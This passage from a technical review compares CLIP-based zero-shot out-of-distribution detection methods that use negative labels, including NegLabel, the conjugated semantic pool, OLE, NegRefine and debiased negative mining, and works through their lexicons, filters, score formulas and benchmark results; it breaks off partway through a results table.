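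The two methods' sensitivity to wording supports this reading. Both papers tested eight nearly identical prompts, including ones with "dark", "blurry" and "cropped". *OT-DETECTOR*'s average FPR95 stayed between 21.48% and 26.12%, while NegLabel's ranged from 25.40% to 54.00%. With any of those three words, NegLabel did worse than MCM did with its usual prompt. The comparison is imperfect because *OT-DETECTOR* also combines many crops of each image and tunes one setting separately for each OOD collection. MCM could react differently to these changes in wording.

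Jiang and colleagues suggest that positive words such as "nice" make OOD images less similar to the ID prompts, and that words such as "dark" do the opposite. In their results, however, most of the benefit comes from dropping "a photo of a", since using the label alone gives 8.4 of the 11.4 points of improvement. Adding "The nice" then makes results slightly worse on SUN and Places and improves them only on Textures, by almost 16 points. They chose the prompt on the same four collections that they use for their main result, and a user whose OOD images are mostly scenes might do better without "The nice".

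### Why the plants are so easy

NegLabel misclassifies only 1.91% of the iNaturalist images as in-distribution (ID). Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that ImageNet-1k has many animal and food classes while the iNaturalist images show plants, so the iNaturalist class names are farther from ImageNet-1k's than those of any other collection. They add that SUN and Places photographs often contain things besides the labelled scene, which makes them easier to confuse with ID images.

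The difference in subject cannot be the whole explanation, because MCM accepts 32.20% of the same plants when given the same ID names. The lexicon must also contain words for the plants. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with about 17,000 common English nouns and adjectives in place of WordNet. NegLabel's FPR95 on the plants rose from 1.91% to 65.43%, about twice MCM's, while its results on SUN and Places hardly changed.

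In the counting model, the plant images have a low p₁ and a high p₂. Few ID images show plants, so ID images seldom match botanical names, while the OOD images can match the many botanical names in WordNet. Chen and colleagues estimated p₂ as the average softmax probability of a single WordNet negative label on OOD images. This estimate was highest for iNaturalist, followed by SUN, Places and Textures. NegLabel's FPR95 rises in the same order, although four collections are too few to establish a general rule.

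The plants also account for about 40% of NegLabel's improvement over MCM in average FPR95 on the benchmark. On the other three collections, MCM averages 47.8% and NegLabel 33.2%. With the prompt "A photo of a", NegLabel averages 48.5% on these three, so without the change of prompt its advantage over MCM would come entirely from the plants.

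## Which lexicon, and what to add to it

NegLabel's poor result on the plants when its lexicon was common English words shows that the lexicon limits which OOD images the detector can recognize, however good the selection rule is. Using a larger lexicon to fix this can make detection worse.

### Coverage

Coverage is the chance that an OOD image activates at least one negative label. It depends on the whole list, unlike p₂, the rate at which OOD images activate an average label. Suppose 100 OOD images include ten of phones and ten of cacti, and the list starts with one label, "smartphone". The table gives invented figures for this case.

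| Negative labels | Average activation rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| smartphone | 10% | 10% |
| smartphone, mobile phone, cellphone | 10% | 10% |
| smartphone, idealism | 5% | 10% |
| smartphone, cactus | 10% | 20% |
| smartphone, portable item | 20% | 35% |

The two synonyms don't improve coverage because the same ten images activate all three labels. No image activates "idealism". "Portable item" isn't the name of any class, but 30 images match it, and 25 of those don't show phones.

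If M labels activate independently, each at a rate p₂, coverage is 1 − (1 − p₂)^M. With 10,000 labels and a rate of one in 5,000, coverage is 86%. If those labels consisted of 1,000 sets of ten perfect synonyms, it would be 18%.

However, because NegLabel divides its negative labels into groups, it can reliably detect an OOD image only if the image matches labels in many groups better than it matches the ID names.

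Selecting distant words also leaves some gaps in coverage. Chen and colleagues show a photograph of a waffle from the Textures dataset that their detector accepts as "waffle iron", an ID class. They attribute the absence of "waffle" from the negative labels to the filter that removes words close to the ID names.

### Why a larger lexicon can do worse

Chen and colleagues ran NegLabel with four lexicons, using only the nouns and adjectives in each. The common-word lexicon comes from a frequency list based on a trillion-word Google corpus, and the largest comes from a list of 370,000 English words tagged by part of speech. The table shows FPR95.

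| Lexicon | Candidates | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 17,000 | 65.43% | 24.22% | 34.83% | 67.75% | 43.02% |
| WordNet 2.0 | 70,000 | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
| WordNet 3.0 | 121,000 | 2.18% | 25.12% | 41.85% | 47.59% | 29.19% |
| Part-of-speech list | 319,000 | 6.23% | 26.50% | 44.56% | 51.19% | 32.12% |

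The average in the first row does not match the four results beside it, whose mean is 48.06%, so either the average or at least one of the results must be a misprint. Either way, the common words have the highest average error.

Common words are enough for the scenes in Places, where they do slightly better than WordNet, but they fail on plants and textures, which need more specialized vocabulary. With more than 70,000 candidates, however, results get worse on all four collections.

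Chen and colleagues give two reasons. Larger lexicons contain more words that images almost never activate, such as "Lyapunov condition" (a term from probability theory) and the names of people who aren't famous. They also contain more near-synonyms, which add little coverage.

These reasons explain why extra words might not help, but they don't fully explain why extra words do harm. A word that no image resembles has almost no effect on any score, unless it takes the place of a useful word. Near-synonyms can do harm by multiplying a collision. In the earlier example of a husky with a prominent sled, one matching negative label reduced the score to 0.990. If the list had ten near-synonyms for "sled", all in different groups, the score would fall to about 0.905, below the OOD machine part's 0.916. But synonyms also multiply correct matches, so their net effect depends on whether collisions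 or correct matches are more common.

The number of negative labels may matter too. Chen and colleagues keep 15% of the candidates by default. If they used this setting for every lexicon, the number of labels ranged from about 2,600 for the common words to about 48,000 for the part-of-speech list. NegLabel also gets worse when it uses that many words from WordNet.

To separate the effect of word choice from that of word count, Jiang and colleagues drew 70,000 candidates at random from the nouns and adjectives of the part-of-speech list and kept 10,000, as they did with WordNet. FPR95 was 30.59%, still 5.2 points higher than with WordNet, so most of the gap between the two lexicons comes from the kind of words they contain.

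### Wikipedia titles and words from a language model

Jiang and colleagues also tried Wikipedia article titles, again with 70,000 random candidates and 10,000 negative labels. The table compares the sources with MCM.

| Source of negative labels | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| Part-of-speech list | 92.84% | 30.59% |
| Wikipedia titles, English | 88.16% | 47.78% |
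| Wikipedia titles, French | 88.46% | 54.65% |
| None (MCM) | 90.82% | 43.93% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that negative labels work reasonably well with several sources and even across languages. The Wikipedia results do not support this, because both sets of titles do worse than MCM on both measures, and even 10,000 random WordNet words do better than either set.

English titles lower FPR95 on the plants to 20.89%, from 32.20% with MCM, but raise it on Textures to 86.68%, from 58.50%. One likely reason is that many encyclopedia articles are about particular people, organizations and events, whose names CLIP often cannot match to a picture, and few titles describe how a surface looks.

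A much shorter list can work if its words suit the outliers. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a language model to suggest names of possible outlier classes. With 100 names and the best of five tested values of a scoring parameter, its average FPR95 was 31.68%, compared with 42.77% for MCM. NegLabel with 100 random WordNet words had an FPR95 of 45.00%, though it uses a different score and prompt.

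Tripling the list to 300 names left the average at 31.77%, so the additional names added no useful coverage. The suggested names helped only with plants and scenes. With 100 names, FPR95 on Textures rose from 57.85% to 62.16%.

### The conjugated semantic pool

Chen and colleagues argue that a negative label can be any phrase that OOD images match more often than ID images do, even if it is not in a dictionary. The detector only has to decide whether an image is ID or OOD. They call their set of invented phrases the conjugated semantic pool.

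1. **Build.** They keep WordNet's nouns as they are and join its adjectives at random to 14 broad nouns: area, creature, environment, item, landscape, object, pattern, place, scene, space, structure, thing, view and vista. This produces phrases such as "white creature", "valuable item" and "communal place". NegLabel, by contrast, uses each adjective as a label by itself.
2. **Filter.** NegMining ranks the candidates by their distance from the ID names, and the detector keeps the farthest 15%. If the ID classes include cats and butterflies, for example, the filter may remove "white creature".
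3. **Score.** The detector uses the NegLabel score with the same temperature and grouping. It combines several prompts for each label into one vector beforehand, so the extra prompts do not slow down testing.

The word "conjugated" refers to the contrast between the phrases and ordinary class names. "Cat" groups images of one kind of thing with many properties, such as white cats, tabby kittens and yawning cats, while "white creature" groups many kinds of things that share one property, such as white cats, white butterflies and polar bears. If the list lacks "peacock", a photograph of a white peacock can still match "white creature".

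Chen and colleagues checked whether OOD images activate the phrases often and independently, as the counting model requires. Averaged over the four collections, a phrase had 2.6 times the softmax probability of a WordNet noun. The ratio was 11 on Textures but below 0.25 on the plants. They explain that the plant images look too much alike for phrases about visual properties to help.

To check independence, they found each WordNet label's most similar other label. Adding the phrases gave only 3.94% of the original labels a closer neighbor, and the average similarity to the nearest neighbor rose only from 0.8721 to 0.8726. Few phrases therefore duplicate an existing label. But the test gives little evidence of whether the phrases duplicate one another. "Snowy place" and "wintry landscape" would probably activate together, as "smartphone" and "cellphone" do.

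### Checking the 7.89-point gain

Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method improves FPR95 by 7.89 points over earlier work. This matches their main results, where the average FPR95 is 25.40% for NegLabel and 17.51% for their method. The second figure is the mean of ten random runs, which varied little (standard deviation 0.12 points).

Some of the improvement comes from the new method's use of several prompts instead of NegLabel's single one, rather than from the phrases. The table shows FPR95 for an ablation that uses several prompts for every set of labels except in the first row, which is NegLabel's published result.

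| Negative labels | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel as published | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
| Nouns only | 1.40% | 16.63% | 33.90% | 57.62% | 27.39% |
| Nouns and single adjectives | 1.51% | 16.52% | 32.00% | 47.39% | 24.36% |
| Phrases only | 13.94% | 17.58% | 32.43% | 18.74% | 20.67% |
| Nouns and phrases | 1.54% | 13.82% | 29.69% | 25.78% | 17.71% |

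The third row has the same kinds of labels as NegLabel, so the new prompts account for 1.04 points of the gain. Replacing single adjectives with phrases accounts for 6.65 points. The remaining 0.20 points are the difference between the ablation's single run and the average of ten runs.

Nouns and phrases cover different images. Nouns are needed for the plant images, because phrases alone accept 13.94% of them, while phrases do far better on Textures. More than 80% of the 6.65-point average improvement comes from Textures, where FPR95 falls by 21.6 points. It falls by 2.7 points on SUN and 2.3 on Places, and barely changes on the plant images.

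The improvement on Textures depends largely on one of the 14 broad nouns. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 random selections of four, seven or ten broad nouns. They point out that every selection beats using no phrases, but their results, including the run with all 14 nouns, fall into two separate ranges.

| Broad nouns used | Runs | Textures FPR95 | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
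| Including "pattern" | 7 | 20.59% to 25.78% | 17.18% to 18.40% |
| Without "pattern" | 9 | 40.74% to 45.73% | 21.06% to 22.10% |

Without "pattern", the phrases improve the average by only 2.3 to 3.3 points over nouns and single adjectives. The Textures classes have names such as "striped" and "waffled", so joining an adjective to "pattern" can produce almost the name of an OOD class. This makes the method closer to the oracle than one would expect from a general list of broad nouns. Several other nouns, such as "landscape", "scene" and "vista", also suit the scenes in SUN and Places.

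Chen and colleagues reply that users can often guess the general type of outlier from where they will use the detector, and can pick broad nouns to match. That is reasonable advice for a working system, but the benchmark result depends on a good guess, and a user who guesses wrong should expect a smaller gain.

The phrases help with every lexicon that Chen and colleagues tried. FPR95 falls from 29.19% to 18.75% with WordNet 3.0, and from 32.12% to 24.42% with the part-of-speech list. The 70,000-word version of WordNet is still the best of the four. The phrases also make filtering less important. Without removing any labels from the pool, FPR95 is 22.82%, compared with 33.91% for NegLabel.

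The evidence is weaker when the OOD classes resemble the ID classes. Chen and colleagues tested this case with small subsets of ImageNet and reran NegLabel with its released settings. Two of their NegLabel results are much worse than those Jiang and colleagues published. The table shows FPR95.

| ID classes | OOD classes | NegLabel, original paper | NegLabel, rerun | With phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
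| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 5.10% | 5.00% | 3.30% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 4.60% | 11.60% | 3.40% |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-100 | 1.68% | 2.50% | 2.22% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | 40.20% | 49.40% | 42.40% |

The phrases beat the rerun on all four tasks but the originally published results on only two. The improvement is much clearer when the ID images show birds and the OOD images show only the backgrounds of those photographs. FPR95 then falls from 29.16% to 12.07%, which is consistent with a large share of the broad nouns describing places.

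### Condensing thousands of names into 200 vectors

*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* condenses its word list rather than enlarging it. Its method, OLE, turns 11,508 nouns from the internet into a small set of vectors called prototypes.

1. A clustering model divides the nouns' text vectors into 500 clusters, and the center of each cluster becomes a prototype. A group of near-synonyms should therefore end up in one prototype instead of counting many times.
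2. OLE measures each prototype's similarity to the nearest ID name and keeps the 10% that are farthest away, which leaves 50. Unlike NegMining's percentile, this rule does not ignore a close match to an isolated class.
3. To cover the space between these prototypes and the ID classes, OLE divides the ID names into five clusters and picks the 30 names at the edge of each. It mixes every such name, with text vector *e*, with its closest prototype *o*:

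$$\tilde o = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha e.$$

Here α is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so each new vector gives the prototype at least as much weight as the ID name. This adds 150 vectors, which don't have to correspond to real words, for a total of 200.

OLE adds these vectors to the softmax of CLIPN, a version of CLIP with an extra text encoder trained on negative prompts. An image that resembles the prototypes then gets lower probabilities for the ID names. The ablation results are averages on the standard ImageNet-1k test.

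| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPN alone | 93.10% | 31.10% |
| With all the nouns | 91.82% | 35.60% |
| Clustering only | 92.71% | 31.45% |
| Filtering only | 92.32% | 32.73% |
| Clustering and filtering | 94.23% | 26.51% |
| With the 150 mixed vectors as well | 94.51% | 24.12% |

Adding all the nouns makes CLIPN worse. The paper explains that the nouns include synonyms of ID names, and that they outnumber the 1,000 ID names so heavily that they take probability away from the ID names even on ID images. Clustering and filtering each recover part of the lost performance, but only the two together outperform CLIPN.

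The final FPR95 is slightly lower than NegLabel's 25.40%, with 200 vectors instead of 10,000. But CLIPN already has a much lower error than MCM before OLE is added, so this result doesn't show that 200 vectors are enough for ordinary CLIP.

OLE also provides some evidence that a lexicon can help without containing the outliers' exact names, at least for plants. Its developers removed every label that overlapped with class names in the OOD test sets, and FPR95 on the plants still fell from 23.94% to 7.61%. When they replaced the internet nouns with class names from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and removed the same overlaps, it fell to 0.89%. However, names of closely related species may have remained on the list.

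### Changing the labels during testing

Even a well-chosen list may lack labels for the images that arrive at test time. In *TINS* (2026), Yang, Feng and colleagues argue that labels fixed before testing cannot cover varied and changing OOD images. *TTL* (2026) likewise argues that a fixed list is finite, while the range of possible outliers is open-ended. AdaNeg (2024) and CoEvo, by Tang and colleagues, address this problem by adapting to incoming test images. *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs* (2026) cites another such method, test-time activated negative labels (TANL).

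TINS converts likely OOD images into new negative text vectors and keeps these away from the ID classes. It lowers average FPR95 on the standard test from 14.04% to 6.72%. That is less than half the oracle's FPR95, although the oracle doesn't learn from test images. TTL uses no outside word list. It estimates whether test images are ID or OOD, uses those estimates to adjust its prompts, and stores the most reliable OOD text vectors for later images.

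These methods need a stream of test images that includes outliers, so they offer little help with a single photograph or the first few in a stream. They also learn from their own predictions, so if the detector misclassifies a husky as an outlier and turns it into a negative label, it becomes more likely to reject the next husky. Yang and colleagues call this ID contamination, and *TTL* includes a separate step to filter out unreliable predictions. An image's score can also depend on which images came before it, which doesn't happen with a fixed list.

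## Negative labels that name an in-distribution class

Some negative labels match ID photographs because they describe the ID class itself, while others match something else in the picture, such as the sled behind a husky. "African daisy", for example, fits almost any photograph of a daisy, so it lowers the scores of the whole class. A detector can deal with such labels before it processes any images. *NegRefine* uses a language model to help remove them. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* keeps them and tries to subtract their effect from the score.

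### Narrower names and proper nouns

*NegRefine* shows two ImageNet photographs that Chen and colleagues' detector wrongly rejected. The table gives the cosine similarities, multiplied by 100.

| Photograph | Best ID names | Best negative labels |
|---|---|---|
| Daisy | daisy 31.9, pinwheel 26.2 | blue-eyed african daisy 34.8, african daisy 34.2 |
| Beach | beach 27.5, sandbar 26.1 | costa rica 31.5, tobago 30.6 |

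In the first case, the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy" is a subcategory of the ID class "daisy". In the second, the negative label is an incorrect proper noun, since the beach is in neither Costa Rica nor Tobago. At a temperature of 0.01, "blue-eyed african daisy" has 18 times the weight of "daisy", and "costa rica" has 55 times the weight of "beach".

These labels alone can't have caused the rejections. With 100 groups, a collision in one group lowers the score by at most 0.01, so the two negative labels listed for each photograph lower it by at most 0.02. In *NegRefine*'s tests, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is 0.91. Each photograph must therefore also have matched labels in many other groups. That is plausible because a lexicon that contains Tobago probably contains dozens of other islands and coastal places, and random grouping spreads them over many groups. Grouping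 therefore gives little protection when an image matches many related labels.

### Why specific names score higher

*NegRefine* attributes the daisy example to CLIP's tendency to give specific labels higher similarity than general ones. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, measured how well such models handle names at different levels of detail. They took the 1,000 ImageNet classes and added the 820 broader categories that WordNet places above them, so a photograph of a leopard also counts as a big cat, a feline, a mammal and an animal.

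They then recognized each broader category in two ways. The direct way compares the image with the category's name, such as "feline". The indirect way takes the image's highest similarity to any ImageNet class within the category, such as "lion", "tiger" or "leopard". They scored both ways by mean average precision, which is 100 if, for every category, all images that belong to it rank above all images that do not.

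| Model | Training data | Broader name used directly | Inferred from the specific names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 400 million web captions | 24.91 | 58.73 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 2 billion web captions | 32.70 | 74.93 |
| UniCL | ImageNet-21K class labels | 38.15 | 41.23 |

For CLIP, the indirect method is more than twice as accurate, and it did better on 775 of the 820 categories. The gap is even wider for a larger model trained on more captions, so scale doesn't remove the problem. UniCL, which was trained on a labeled dataset that includes many broad categories, has almost no gap, but the gap grew again when Xu and colleagues added web captions to its training data.

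This suggests that the captions are a cause. People who post a photograph of a leopard tend to write "leopard" rather than "feline". Xu and colleagues searched OpenCLIP's training data for images similar to those in ImageNet and counted how often their captions contained each class name. The gap in accuracy tended to be larger when captions used the specific names more often relative to the broader one. The correlation was 0.43, so caption frequency explains only part of the effect.

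Specific names help only up to a point, as accuracy fell again for the most finely divided classes, whose names are rare in captions. An obscure Latin species name may therefore harm detection less than "african daisy", which people use in captions.

These results compare images for a fixed label, but a collision depends on how labels compare for a fixed image. A second experiment by Xu and colleagues is closer to that. They gave CLIP a photograph, a correct but minimal text such as "a photo of a dog", and 100 captions that each contained one wrong object. Mean average precision for finding the correct text was only 4.47. It rose only to 55.69 when the captions came from random other images instead. They conclude that similarity depends both on whether a text is true and on whether it is as detailed as a typical training caption.

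That result helps explain the beach example. "Costa rica" doesn't describe what the photograph shows, but it is the kind of caption people write under a picture of a beach. *NegRefine* gives a similar explanation, that CLIP's training data probably associated these places with beaches.

### How such words pass the distance test

With 1,000 ID classes, NegMining's 5th-percentile distance excludes roughly the 50 classes nearest to a candidate word. ImageNet-1k has few flower classes, so "african daisy" can be very close to "daisy" and still count as far from the ID classes.

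"Costa rica" could also pass a stricter rule. It is neither a synonym of "beach" nor a kind of beach, and its text embedding may be far from those of all the ID names. The match appears only when CLIP compares the label with photographs, as with the fern name "Amauropelta" and the triceratops in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*.

Replacing the percentile with the distance to the nearest ID name would catch more words like "african daisy", but Jiang and colleagues found that it made detection slightly worse. One possible reason is that it also excludes words such as "kettle", which is close to "teapot" but names a different object and could help to reject photographs of kettles. Separating "african daisy" from "kettle" requires information about how each word is related to the ID name it is close to.

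### NegRefine's filter

*NegRefine* gets this information from a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It starts from Chen and colleagues' negative labels, which include nouns and invented phrases, and checks each label in two steps.

1. It asks the model whether the label is a proper noun, like the name of an entity. If the answer is yes, it removes the label.
2. It finds the ten ID names closest to the label in CLIP's text space and asks, for each one, whether the label is a subcategory of it. A single yes removes the label.

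The second step covers exactly the classes that the percentile leaves out. It checks each label against only ten ID names, so the filter needs at most about 94,000 questions for the starting list of about 8,500 labels. Checking every label against all 1,000 ID names would take 8.5 million. The filter runs once, before testing, and adds nothing to the time per image.

The proper-noun check removed 1,749 labels, or 20.6% of the list. They include "costa rica", "tobago", "budapest", "saint christopher" and "golden gate bridge". The subcategory check removed 307, or 3.6%, including "african daisy" and "calendula" (daisy), "morchella" (mushroom) and "tandoor" (stove).

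The table shows FPR95 with and without the filter, with everything else unchanged. *NegRefine* uses four OOD collections that differ from the standard ones and were chosen to contain very few hidden ID images.

| OOD set | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.54% | 1.28% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 28.94% | 24.93% |
| Clean (hand-checked images from 12 collections) | 38.75% | 35.37% |
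| NINCO (64 hand-checked classes) | 68.65% | 65.93% |
| Average | 34.47% | 31.88% |

Average AUROC rose from 89.97% to 90.95%, a modest improvement that appears on all four collections. The choice of language model makes little difference. In *NegRefine*'s complete method, which also changes the score for images that match both kinds of label, four models, two of them with only about seven billion parameters, gave average FPR95 values between 30.04% and 30.26%.

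The developers also tested each check separately, using the complete method.

| Checks applied | Labels removed | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.70% |
| Proper nouns | 1,749 | 31.09% |
| Subcategories | 307 | 30.82% |
| Both | about 2,050 | 30.12% |

The subcategory check helps more, although it removes far fewer labels. Its benefit per label removed is about eight times as large. This makes sense because nearly every subcategory label competes with an ID class, while most proper nouns, such as "saint christopher", probably match few ID images.

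The filter checks only for narrower terms, so it can miss other words that compete with an ID name. If "husky" is an ID name, for example, the filter can miss "malamute" and "dog" because neither is a subcategory of it. NegMining's cut-off removes many such words, but a longer list includes them again. This may explain why *NegRefine*'s advantage shrinks as the list grows. With the default 15% of the candidates, the complete method's average FPR95 was 30.12%, against 34.47% for Chen and colleagues' method. With all the candidates, the figures were 32.16% and 33.49%.

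### Why not use WordNet's own hierarchy?

*NegRefine* gives three reasons for using a language model instead of relying on WordNet, which already records which nouns are kinds of others.

- WordNet puts "african daisy" and "daisy" on the same level instead of placing one under the other.
- It scatters related words. Some kinds of mushroom are under "fungus" and others under "fungus genus".
- According to the developers, it can't be used to identify proper nouns.

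The first two examples show real gaps, but the developers do not report results for a filter built on the hierarchy, so it is unclear how much accuracy the language model adds. Such a filter would also give the same result every time and need no model.

The daisy example also depends on what the ID class covers. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so if WordNet does not place African daisies under "daisy", a photograph of an African daisy is arguably OOD. Removing the label makes the detector more likely to accept that photograph. Most users would probably not mind, but someone who wants to tell close relatives apart might. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, labels for close siblings of the ID classes were the more useful ones when the outliers were also close siblings.

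### Does removing proper nouns cost coverage?

The proper-noun check deletes a fifth of the list, and some of the deleted names might have matched OOD images. *NegRefine* argues that deleting them has no effect on OOD detection. If an OOD image shows Tobago, a more general negative label such as "island" will probably match it instead.

This argument conflicts with the paper's own explanation that proper nouns and subcategories do harm because CLIP often gives a specific name a higher similarity than a general one. For the same reason, "island" may match a photograph of Tobago less well than "tobago" does, and perhaps less well than the ID name "beach". NegMining may also have removed "island" from the list because it is close to "beach" and "sandbar".

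The measurements are more favorable. With the complete method, the proper-noun check alone changed FPR95 as follows.

| OOD set | No check | Proper-noun check |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.74% | 1.62% |
| OpenImage-O | 26.23% | 25.15% |
| Clean | 35.26% | 34.34% |
| NINCO | 63.57% | 63.27% |

FPR95 did not get worse on any collection, so removing proper nouns does no net harm on these images. But FPR95 combines two effects. Removing collisions raises the scores of ID images, so the threshold can be higher and more OOD images are rejected. Losing useful matches raises the scores of OOD images, so fewer are rejected. The table shows only that the first effect was at least as large as the second. The difference on NINCO is also smaller than the standard deviation between random runs, which is 0.41 points for the complete method.

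A fairer test would use ID classes that rarely overlap with place names, so that deleting those names would bring little benefit. The *NegRefine* supplement comes close to this test with four specialized sets of ID classes. These are its results for the Places images.

| ID classes | Chen and colleagues' method | NegRefine |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| Bird species | 0.37% | 1.04% |
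| Pet breeds | 0.21% | 0.24% |
| Dishes | 0.01% | 0.00% |

With birds as the ID classes, the number of wrongly accepted images rises from about 37 to 104 out of 10,000. The loss of the best negative label for some scenes could explain this increase. However, these results are for the complete method, which also changes the score, so that change may be responsible instead. All the error rates are also very low.

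The claim that removing proper nouns has no effect is therefore too strong, although the loss in performance was small in every published test. None of these collections consists mainly of things with proper names, such as landmarks, paintings or company logos. A user who expects such outliers should test the detector with and without the check.

Some of the deleted names would not have helped to detect outliers. The Golden Gate Bridge is a suspension bridge, and "suspension bridge" is an ImageNet class, so "Golden Gate Bridge" is a poor negative label for the same reason as "african daisy", even though a language model might not classify a single bridge as a subcategory.

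### Debiased negative mining: subtracting the words that fit

*Debiased Negative Mining* (2026; title shortened) treats the lexicon as a mixture in which a share q of the words are "positive", meaning similar to at least one ID name, and the rest are true negatives. The method estimates how much the positive words add to an image's score and subtracts that amount, without trying to identify which words are faulty.

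For a given image, let Ē be the average exponentiated similarity over a set of words. The average over the whole lexicon is a weighted average of the two parts:

$$\bar E_{\text{lex}} = q\,\bar E_{\text{pos}} + (1-q)\,\bar E_{\text{neg}}.$$

Solving for the part that a detector needs gives

$$\bar E_{\text{neg}} = \frac{\bar E_{\text{lex}} - q\,\bar E_{\text{pos}}}{1-q}.$$

Suppose a quarter of the words are positive, the lexicon average is 5 and the average for positive words is 8. The positive words contribute 0.25 × 8 = 2 to the lexicon average. The other three quarters contribute the remaining 3, so the average for true negatives is 3 / 0.75 = 4, which can be calculated without identifying which words are positive.

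The ideal score would be NegLabel's, computed with true negatives only. For m negative labels, with A as the sum of the exponentials for the ID names, it is approximately A/(A + mĒ_neg). Inserting the estimate gives the debiased score:

$$S = \frac{A}{A + \dfrac{m}{1-q}\left(\bar E_{\text{lex}} - q\,\bar E_{\text{pos}}\right)}.$$

The approximation replaces a random sample of negatives with their average, which is exact only for an infinitely long list. For a finite list, the exact expression has m + 1 terms with alternating signs, and the paper rejects it as too computationally intensive.

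The score needs estimates of two averages. For the lexicon average, the method selects 12,000 words from WordNet by density. It measures how tightly each word's 100 nearest neighbors surround it in text-embedding space:

$$\operatorname{Rep}(i) = -\log \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{100 nearest}} \lVert \tilde e_i - \tilde e_j \rVert^2.$$

The rule keeps the words with the highest values. If a lexicon contained 300 orchid species with similar vectors, each would have many close neighbors and rank high, while an isolated word would rank low. The paper calls words in dense regions the most representative. Unlike NegMining, the rule never uses the ID names, so it selects the same words whether the ID classes are dogs or cars.

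For the positive average, the method needs examples of words that fit an ID class. It makes them by copying the text vector of each ID name, adding random noise with a default standard deviation of 0.001 in each dimension, and scaling the result back to length 1. The other defaults are q = 0.5 and 100 groups, which leaves 120 words in each group. As in NegLabel, the final score is the average over the groups.

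The selection rule does not fit the derivation well, because it picks the densest 12,000 words while the derivation assumes a random sample from the lexicon. Dense regions also contain many near-synonyms, which Chen and colleagues tried to avoid because such words add little coverage.

### What the subtraction does to the ranking

The noise is so small that the copies are almost identical to the originals. With 512 dimensions, the noise vector has a length of about 0.023, and the cosine similarity between a name and its copy is above 0.999. An image's similarities to the name and the copy typically differ by about 0.001, which changes the exponential by about 10%.

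The paper does not examine what follows if one ignores this difference, but the calculation is short. The average for positive words becomes A/K, where K is the number of ID names. With 1,000 ID names, 120 words per group, q = 0.5 and N as the total for the negative labels in the group, the score for one group is

$$S = \frac{A}{A + 2N - 0.12A} = \frac{1}{0.88 + 2N/A}.$$

This depends only on the ratio of A to N and rises with it. The same is true of NegLabel's score for a group, A/(A + N), so the two scores rank all images in the same order when given the same words. Within one group, the subtraction changes the scores but cannot correct any mistakes. For the same reason, Fu and colleagues' test with the ID names as extra negative labels left the ranking unchanged.

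The correction is far too small for the daisy photograph. The label "blue-eyed african daisy" adds about 36 times the exponential for "daisy" to the denominator of its group, and the correction subtracts 0.12 times that exponential. The method assumes that a positive word matches an image about as well as an average ID name does, and it doesn't account for the extra similarity that CLIP gives to specific names. It also subtracts the same multiple of A in every group, whether or not the group contains a negative label for a daisy.

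Averaging over groups leaves a small opening for the subtraction to matter. The formula for one group equals

$$S = 1.136 \times \frac{A}{A + 2.27N}.$$

The constant in front does not affect the ranking, so the method ranks images as NegLabel would if every negative label counted 2.27 times. This weighting can change the order when N differs between groups, but the effect is probably slight. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, results hardly changed between 50 and 200 words per group, although the larger groups have about four times the total. The weight also varies little for moderate values of q (it is 1.13 at q = 0.1), which fits the paper's report that results are stable over a wide range of q.

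The ranking is preserved only if the denominator stays positive, which the formula does not guarantee. The paper sets a weight equal to the number of negative labels but does not say whether, after grouping, that number is the 120 words in a group or all 12,000. The table shows the noise-free group score for both cases.

| A/N in the group | NegLabel | Debiased, weight 120 | Debiased, weight 12,000 |
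|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.926 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.134 | −0.093 |

With a weight of 12,000, the clearest ID images would get negative scores and the detector would reject them. The good published results suggest the code uses 120. When q is 0.5, even that weight is safe only with at least 120 ID classes. With 100 classes, the score for a group becomes A/(2N − 0.2A), which is negative once A exceeds 10N. The paper's tests all use 200 classes or more, so the problem does not appear in them. Someone with a short list of classes should lower q or use smaller groups.

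Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) used the same mathematics earlier, in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, to train image encoders to separate each image from randomly drawn others, some of which show the same kind of thing. They split the random images into same-class and different-class parts, subtracted the same-class part, and derived an error bound of the same form. As a safeguard, they also set a floor under the difference so that it could not become negative.

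Chuang and colleagues used the subtraction in a training loss, where it raised accuracy on STL10, a collection of small photographs, by 4.26 points and accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 73.58% to 74.6%. It could do so because changing the shape of a loss changes how strongly each example influences the model, even if the order of the losses stays the same. In a detector with a fixed model, by contrast, only the order of the scores matters.

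### Where the improvement comes from

On the standard ImageNet-1k test, debiased negative mining averages 94.52% AUROC and 22.37% FPR95. The table compares its FPR95 with that of Jiang and colleagues' two selection rules. All three methods use the prompt "The nice {label}."

| OOD set | 10,000 random words | 10,000 words from NegMining | Debiased, 12,000 dense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 9.11% | 1.91% | 1.78% |
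| SUN | 28.67% | 20.53% | 16.90% |
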